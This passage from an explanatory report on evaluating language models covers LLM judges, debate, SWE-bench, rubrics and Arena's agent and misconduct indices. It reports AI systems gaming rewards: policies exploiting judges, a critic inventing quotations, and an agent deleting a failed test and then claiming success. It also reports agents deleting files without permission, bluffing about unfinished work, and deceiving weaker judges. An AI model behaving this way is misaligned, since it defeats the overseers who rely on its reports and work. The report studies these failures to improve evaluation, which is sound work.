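where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's on the tested model's answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. No other unbiased method can do better. Even a million verdicts from such a judge could therefore make 400 labels worth at most 800. The result covers yes-or-no verdicts, and a slightly weaker version holds for graded scores. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, they found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones, which is rarely the case a developer of a new model cares about.

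A judge with a high agreement rate still needs this kind of correction. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of a model's answers, the average score it gives that model can still be up to 15 points too high or too low. With 85% agreement on each of two models, the judge is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

### Why old labels do not carry over

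The labels have to come from the trained model's own answers, which makes the method expensive. Another correction seems to avoid this cost. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's approval gives

accuracy = (approval − F) / (T − F)

where T and F are the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If T and F were fixed properties of the judge, a developer could measure them once and use them to correct the scores of every later model.

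*More Convincing, Not More Correct* shows that training against the judge changes F. Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of the policy's correct answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones. After training, it accepted about 91.8% of all answers. Correcting that figure with the pre-training rates gives an accuracy of (91.8 − 65.1) / (96.4 − 65.1), or 85%, which is 65 points above the true accuracy of 20%.

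Fresh labels would have revealed that F had risen to 90.6%, but they would not have rescued the formula. T − F was by then only about 0.06, and dividing by such a small number turns an error of one point in the approval rate into an error of about 17 points in the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives how the number of labels needed to beat the uncorrected score grows as a judge gets worse. If the judge is right about a share q of both correct and wrong answers, the number is proportional to

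2q / (2q − 1)²

A judge that is right 55% of the time needs about 40 times as many labels as one that is right 90% of the time.

The judge's error rates can differ between models even when nobody has trained on the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions. T − F was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Fiedler reports that using one model's rates to correct both can reverse a comparison, so that the better model appears worse with high confidence. In simulations with a poor judge, a large enough difference between the models' error rates made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one. Fiedler recommends measuring T − F separately for each model before sharing any labels between them, but this requires many of the labels that sharing would save.

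If training has produced answers that also mislead hurried readers, an estimate corrected with fresh labels from those readers will approach their win rate, errors included. Careful labels are slow to collect, and every new version of the model needs new ones. The correction also changes only the reported win rate. The policy has still learned whatever the judge rewarded, and a developer who wants a better policy has to change the verdicts used in training.

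### Hardening a judge and keeping it up to date

The most direct way to improve those verdicts is to train the judge on the answers that fooled it. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhao and colleagues showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that even strong judges accept answers because of trivial surface features, and a related project produced a reward model that is more resistant to these features.

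Such hardening works against crude exploits, and some judges resist them very well. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the answer-matching model xVerify was almost immune to all 14 kinds of non-answer. A developer could also use an audit of exposure to decide which of a judge's flaws to fix first. But hardening relies on a list of known exploits, just as style control relies on a list of known features. The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judges were complete, tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, and there is no particular reason to expect a judge hardened against stray symbols to reject them.

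*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges on 12 known biases, including length, position, an authoritative tone and flattery. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised reward model, both strong judges for their time, were highly susceptible to several of them.

A judge trained on answers from one generation of models can also become less reliable as new models appear. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on pairs of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. Some judges saw only answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, while others saw only answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. The study covered all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods.

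The judges adapted to the kind of answers they saw in training. In all nine combinations, the judge trained on older answers was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older models', and retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on the same newer test pairs by 0.3 to 7.6 points. If the newer models' mistakes were simply harder to spot, the retrained judge would also have been less accurate on the newer answers, but in eight of the nine combinations it was more accurate on them than on the older ones.

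Singh and colleagues found that training judges further on newer answers recovered much of the loss, without retraining them from scratch. New questions were a larger problem. Judges did worse on questions that were not in their training data in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10 points, even when the answers came from the same models.

Nobody in this study trained a policy against the judges, so the losses reflect only ordinary change in the answers, which is probably milder than change directed at a judge's weaknesses. A judge with much broader training may also age more slowly. Arena's AutoEval, trained on millions of votes, still ranked later models almost exactly as voters did. A developer who regularly retrains the judge during a training run must collect new correct labels on the policy's latest answers, and the expense of such labels also limits statistical correction.

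### Having the judge answer first

Judges often accept a wrong solution to a problem they could have solved. In Zhou's experiment, the Qwen3-4B judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, but it accepted most of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to the judge anchoring on the plausible answers it sees.

A judge told to work out the answer independently and to reject when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which remained visible, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%. A Llama judge given the same requirement accepted 3.5%. Hiding the policy's answer altogether worked equally well. On all 1,319 test problems, the Qwen judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

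The improvement has a simple explanation. A judge that commits to its own answer and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If its own answer doesn't depend on the policy's, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (judge's own accuracy)

For a judge with 93% accuracy, the limit is 7%. The actual rate is lower because the judge and the policy usually make different mistakes. The 71.9% rate under the weaker instruction is more than ten times the limit, so the judge could not have been following its instruction to work independently.

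The procedure also resisted exploitation when Zhou used it as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same problems rose from 65% to 89%. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, but even rewarding true correctness raised it by only about three points in this setup. The experiment therefore shows that committing first prevents exploitation, but it provides little evidence about how much a policy can learn from that reward.

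The judge had an unusual advantage, though. Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning, which left the policy with about 20% accuracy. The judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems, so its answers were almost as good as an answer key. A weaker judge benefits less from committing first, as Zhou found when selecting the best of 16 programs written by a small Qwen3 model. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the gap between approval and the programs' true success rate from 38 points to 23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap grew from 59 points to 64, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

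The procedure is least useful when the policy is better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that grading by the judge's own answers can completely reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might get 80% of a set of two-choice questions right. Two models also get those questions right, plus some of the rest, for accuracies of 85% and 90%. The models disagree with the judge only on the extra questions they get right, so the 85% model matches the judge on 95% of questions and the 90% model on 90%. A policy trained on these verdicts would earn more reward by copying the judge's mistakes.

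Win rates mostly measure performance on tasks that have no single correct answer for a judge to commit to. A judge could write its own letter of condolence before reading the policy's, but two good letters need not resemble each other, and rewarding resemblance would only teach the policy to write like the judge. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this for future work. In medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the rubrics were fixed in advance, and a policy still learned to satisfy them with longer, less accurate answers. Committing first may be more useful for the parts of an open-ended response that have one correct answer, such as a date or a dosage.

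### Training with an opponent

Debate uses the policy's own abilities to help a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one model in two roles. As the generator, it solved a mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share v of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − v. After training, the developer discards the critic and uses only the generator's first answer.

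Any trick that makes wrong solutions convincing gives the critic an incentive to expose it. The results support this, within limits:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the peak accuracy lost by using the judge instead of true answers ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)). Comparing peaks probably understates debate's practical value. Accuracy levelled off near its peak with debate but declined after its peak without it, and a developer with no answer key would not have known when to stop to avoid that decline. With debate, the generator also stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

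The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction the critic would probably exploit the judge by default. In a summary of the work, they report that even with the limit, the critic wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge had to reject a catastrophic error. A word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

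Instructions did little to change this behaviour. Some critics had been told to confirm correct solutions and to object only to serious flaws, but after training that rewarded them only for rejections, they argued and quibbled just like critics told to attack.

Against the weakened judge, which had no hidden reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. When the generator could reply, the weakened judge's accuracy declined more slowly, and the policy became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no reply. An additional reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

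Part of the remaining loss seems to come from the judge. In a separate experiment, the critic trained with access to the true answers and learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict, possibly because the judge couldn't follow its explanations.

Other evidence on debate is mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which a debate-trained generator also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. They note that, unlike in their own study, the policy had largely mastered its easier problems before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, an untrained critic was no better than no critic, so the critic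 has to improve along with the generator, which makes training slower and harder to keep stable.

All of this concerns mathematics, where a critic can point to a particular false step. Two readers of a letter may disagree about its tone without either being mistaken, and a critic rewarded only for rejections could find something to attack in any letter. Kenton and colleagues propose testing debate on open-ended tasks by using a stronger held-out judge in place of known correct answers. The refusing writer earned high marks from such a judge, so human readers would need to confirm a good result in that test.

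## The case for measuring outcomes, and how well outcome measures hold up

Most of the remedies that worked against exploitation relied on something besides a verdict, such as a reference answer or the judge's own solution. Supporters of outcome measures go further, arguing that a measure of quality should record whether the answer served its purpose. People ask for code because they want it to run, and for medical advice because they want to get well, and a reader's preference is at best indirect evidence of whether the answer achieved that.

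Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has a commercial interest in the question, sums up its complaint about Arena's votes as "If it looks better, it wins." The company says padding, heavy formatting, emojis and flattery are the fastest ways to climb the leaderboard because nobody checks the facts. In July 2026 Arena partly addressed this by launching a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes.

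Training experiments support measuring outcomes on tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues' policy and Wang's larger policy both became more accurate when rewarded using true answers than when rewarded by a judge. But the same true answers were used to measure accuracy, so a policy could gain reward only by becoming more accurate. In ordinary development, the "outcome" is usually a set of tests, a checklist or a user's click, and a model can earn reward from any of these without producing the result the developer wants.

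### Checked answers and tests

The simplest outcome measure is the share of a model's final answers that match reference answers. It suits mathematics and short factual questions. The measure ignores reasoning, so a lucky guess gets full credit, and the checking program can misread a correct answer, as Wang's program sometimes did.

For code, tests take the place of the reference answer. SWE-bench (2023) uses real problems that developers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and should still pass, to catch anything the change breaks. The score is the share of problems on which every test passes.

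Many of the original SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

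One reason was that the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 49 problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and another seven problems had other faults.

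OpenAI had picked problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

The other reason was that models had seen the problems during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite both, down to the line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning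 that the project had added it around version 4.1.

The two faults make each other worse, because an overly specific test fails an engineer who writes a good fix under a different name but passes a model that has memorized the original. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI does not show that memorization explains all 31, but gains of that size were no longer good evidence of skill. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix.

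The weakness comes from a fixed answer that can leak and doesn't involve fooling a judge. A win rate on new prompts is less exposed to this weakness.

Incomplete tests can also be exploited. The policies that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two easy tests learned to write incorrect programs that passed them. An agent with access to the tests can more simply alter or delete them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overstatement of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. SWE-bench avoids this by running hidden tests after the model has finished, but a developer who judges an agent by whether the project's own tests pass lacks this protection.

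### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Code can pass good tests and still be unfit to merge into the project it was written for. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean that about 30% of problems ended in a change that passed the tests and was fit to merge.

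The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change after comments. METR therefore does not read the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. But together with OpenAI's audit, the study shows that the same tests rejected good solutions and passed unsatisfactory ones, and these errors could not be assumed to cancel out in the score.

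Cognition, which makes coding agents, built the FrontierCode benchmark around the maintainer's decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they write good code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by the project's maintainers. These criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, a clean build and style, and the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1%.

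A maintainer's decision to merge a change is closer to what a developer wants than a passing test, but it again depends on a judge. Maintainers disagree about style, which is why METR had to adjust for noise. A model trained on their criteria could learn to satisfy the wording rather than the intent. A merge is also an early outcome, since an accepted change can still cause a failure months later.

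In a method Arena calls Interaction-as-a-Judge, a model operates an application through its interface and evaluates what happens. Reinforcement learning with a reward based only on this interaction raised a model's Arena score by 50 points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of votes against its earlier version. This is encouraging because the reward came from using the application and the gain appeared in people's votes. A judge that uses the application is harder to fool with an attractive page that doesn't work, although it can check only the features it tries.

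### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question, which answer is better, with many narrow ones. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known example. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for them. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 in the original version, decides which criteria an answer meets, and

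score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care, 5 for asking about current medication and 5 for explaining the warning signs, and subtracts 8 for a wrong dosage. An answer that recommends emergency care, asks about medication and gets the dosage wrong scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 35%.

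Narrow questions are easier to judge consistently. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on a subset of the criteria about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But the answers came from models that had not been trained to satisfy the rubric, so the agreement may not hold for models that have been. A benchmark's correlation with Arena has the same limitation.

Padding can raise an answer's score even when the judge applies every criterion correctly, because a rubric usually rewards content for being present. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 20% chance of meeting a 5-point criterion and a 5% chance of triggering an 8-point penalty. Its expected value is 0.2 × 5 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.6 points, so training will favour adding it, even though four times out of five it earns nothing and wastes the patient's time. Ten such paragraphs add six points on average. The score ignores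 the answer's length and how hard it is to find the important sentence, unless a physician wrote a criterion for that.

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy behaved much as this arithmetic predicts, gaining rubric points with longer and less accurate answers. The policies in *Rubric Dropout* also gained points without improving. Rubrics also failed to protect the judge itself in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

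Adding more penalties to the rubric would help, but only against faults that its writers foresee. Most of the important faults in a prescription or a tax return are known in advance, but to penalize dull essays the writers would have to list every way an essay can be dull.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. In October 2026, Arena reported training image generators on 5 million of its visitors' votes together with explicit rubrics. This took one open model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. Arena visitors' votes also determine that ranking, so the result shows that the combination wins votes but is little evidence that the rubrics corrected the voters' biases.

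### Experts comparing finished work

OpenAI's remedy for leaked answers and faulty tests is to pay experts. It cites GDPval, a benchmark it introduced in 2025, as an example for future evaluations to follow. According to OpenAI, specialists write the tasks privately, which makes them less likely to appear in training data, and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole.

The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief, producing an engineering drawing or preparing a nursing care plan. The task writers had an average of 14 years' experience. For each task, a professional produced a finished piece of work, and another expert in the same occupation compared it with a model's version without knowing which was which. When the benchmark appeared, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on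 47.6% of tasks in the public subset. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

GDPval is a win rate, although it is often described as an alternative to preference scores. It has prompts, a baseline and a judge, and its headline number is a share of comparisons. Its baseline and judge are better, though. The judge knows the work, and the baseline is a human professional. A score near 50% therefore means that the judge rates the model's work about level with a professional's, which a score against Gemini 2.0 Flash can't show.

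GDPval's headline figures also count ties as successes. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% scores 60% by this method, but 50% if a tie counts as half a win. Comparing a GDPval figure with an AlpacaEval figure therefore requires knowing how each one counts ties.

Expert judges notice appearance too. In OpenAI's original study, Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher overall score than GPT-5, doing particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Layout is part of the job for a slide deck, but experts who see only the finished work may not redo the calculations behind it. The study also did not track how the work fared in use, such as whether a client accepted a brief or whether a part made from a drawing fitted.

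The main obstacle is the cost of expert grading, which OpenAI acknowledges. If a comparison takes an hour, grading one model on the 220 public tasks with three experts per task takes 660 hours. OpenAI therefore also built an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts on about 66% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on about 71%. These rates are close, but both come from ordinary models, and the grader is another LLM judge. The testing company Artificial Analysis also has a language model compare the finished work in its version, GDPval-AA, and converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings. GDPval-AA uses professional tasks but no professional judges, so everything in the earlier sections about held-out judges applies to its ratings.

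### What agents do in use

Usage data avoids invented tasks altogether. In June 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or web search. Visitors bring their own work, and in one week they brought 160,480 tasks. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. For each signal, the score is

effect of model m = (average outcome in sessions given m) − (average outcome across a fixed mix of models)

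If 62% of sessions with a model succeed and the average across the mix is 55%, the effect is +7 percentage points. Random assignment removes the bias that arises when users choose their own model, since those users differ in skill and in the difficulty of their tasks. It cannot correct a signal that records the wrong thing, which is a problem with all five signals in the first version to some degree.

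| Signal | What counts as success | What it can reward wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" | Unfinished work that looks finished |
| Praise or complaint | Praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | Flattery and charm |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's response to a correction | Giving way when the user is wrong |
| Recovery from command errors | Few further commands before one runs without an error | Commands written to suppress error messages |
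| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that does not exist | Avoiding tools that the task needs |

The middle column follows Arena's definitions. The dangers in the last column are mostly inferred, but Arena has observed two of the habits behind them. Agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing", and a user who cannot read code has little defence against it. Agents also often sound firm with a user but give way under pressure, which Arena calls "bluster".

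The signals also rank models differently. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers 69 models and more than a million sessions, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 third with 1,329. On task completion alone, Sonnet leads 1,346 to 1,338. Fable's overall lead of 158 points must therefore come from the other signals, which cover praise, response to corrections and reliability with commands. These figures give a developer who cares only about finished tasks no reason to pay $33 for a typical task with Fable when Sonnet costs about $8.

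Retention, the share of users who come back, appeals to companies because people tend to abandon a tool that fails them. But people also return because a tool flatters them or already holds their files. They may return less often to an assistant that solves a problem permanently than to one that leaves part of it unsolved. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had similar faults in the GPT-4o case.

For this reason it makes sense to record specific misconduct as well as satisfaction. In October 2026 Arena published its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), lists the three kinds of misconduct the index covers: taking actions the user did not ask for, misattributing statements or facts, and falsely claiming to have completed a task. Arena found that newer generations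 of models behaved better, but that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not. In its summary, Arena listed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models, with Opus 5.5 sixth in the preliminary ranking.

Arena's argument for such measures, as IT之家 quotes it, is that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model notices that it is being tested. Real sessions give a model less reason to suspect a test. (Arena made the argument while announcing $200 million of new investment, and it sells evaluations.)

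Reading 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take a person 15,000 hours, so an index of this size almost certainly relies on language models for most of the labelling. Their errors can distort the results, especially because misconduct is rare. Suppose 2% of a model's sessions contain a false claim of completion, and the labeller catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the honest sessions. It will flag 3.8% of all sessions, and more than half of the flags will be wrong. If another model makes false claims equally often but words them so convincingly that the labeller catches only 45%, the labeller will flag 2.9% of its sessions, and the model will score better because its false claims are harder to detect.

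Sampling error also matters here. Ninety thousand sessions divided among 27 models is about 3,300 each, and at a true rate of 2% the 95% confidence interval is about half a percentage point either way. That is precise enough to distinguish models with very different rates, but not to rank models with similar ones.

Arena's newest ranking, from December 2026, replaces real use with a controlled test. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 models with downloadable weights, in a sandbox cut off from the internet. Each model received every request five times, and other language models graded whether it had actually helped. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

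Actions are worth recording because in 29.5% of the ranking's cases, a model began to act on the request before refusing it, and a judge who read only the final message would have seen just the refusal. An average compliance rate can also hide a good deal of variation between requests. M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs. If that rate had been the same for every request, it would have complied at least once in five attempts on about 95% of requests (1 − 0.558⁵), but it did so on 68.3%. On those requests it complied in about 65% of runs (44.2 / 68.3), and on the other 31.7% it never complied.

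### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction does without an answer key and without a judge of quality. Economists developed it to encourage honest reports in cases where nobody can check them. It scores one model's answer, A, by how much it helps to predict another model's answer, B, to the same question x:

score = log P(B given A and x) − log P(B given x)

A third model, the predictor, supplies the probabilities. It does not need the right answer to do this. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.5 from the question alone. If reading A raises this to 0.8, A scores log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If A is misleading and lowers the probability to 0.3, A scores −0.51.

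The method is based on the idea that honest answers to a question have a common cause, the truth, so each carries information about the others. With an ideal predictor, the average score equals the mutual information between A and B, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A model cannot increase the mutual information by adding noise to its honest answers or replacing them with made-up ones.

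Qiu, Carroll and Allen applied the idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (January 2026). They took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made less truthful and trained it with a peer-prediction reward, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness. They also compared peer prediction with LLM judges in evaluations of deceptive models. The judges did worse than chance against models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction resisted deception better as the size difference grew. If this holds more widely, peer prediction could help supervise a policy that is more capable than its judge, a case where committing to an answer first works badly.

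The method measures shared information, though, and models share errors as well as knowledge. If most models believe the same myth, an answer that repeats it will predict the others better than a correct answer will. The shared errors reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggest that this is a practical concern. A correct insight also scores low if no other model shares it. In theory, a model could even lie consistently without lowering its score. If it always answered "yes" when it meant "no", its answers would give just as much information to a predictor that had learned the code, and models trained together on such a reward might develop their own codes. Letters of condolence remain hard to assess, because two good ones may have little in common.

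### The measures compared

| Measure | What it observes | Who judges | Known weakness | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Whether the final answer matches a known one | A program | Answers leak into training data; lucky guesses count | Mathematics, short factual questions |
| Software tests | Whether code behaves as the tests require | A program | Tests reject valid solutions or miss faults; models remember the original fix | Well-specified programming |
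| Fitness to merge | Whether a change meets a project's standards | Tests, plus criteria written by maintainers | Maintainers disagree; later failures go unseen | Work on existing software |
| Rubric score | Which listed criteria an answer meets | Usually an LLM judge | Rewards padding; misses unlisted faults | Advice with known essentials and dangers |
| Expert comparison | Whether an expert prefers the work to a professional's | Experts, or an LLM judge in cheaper versions | Slow and expensive; appearance still counts | Finished professional documents |
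| Task completion | Whether the user approves the result | The user | Rewards work that only looks complete | Tasks whose results the user can check |
| Retention | Whether the user returns | No one directly | Rewards flattery, habit and unfinished business | Long-term product decisions, with other measures |
| Misconduct rate | How often an agent oversteps or makes false claims | Probably language models, at this scale | Rewards concealment; labelling errors swamp rare events | Agents with access to files and accounts |
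| Peer prediction | How well an answer predicts other models' answers | A predictor model | Rewards shared errors; undervalues original answers | Questions with a common truth but no answer key |
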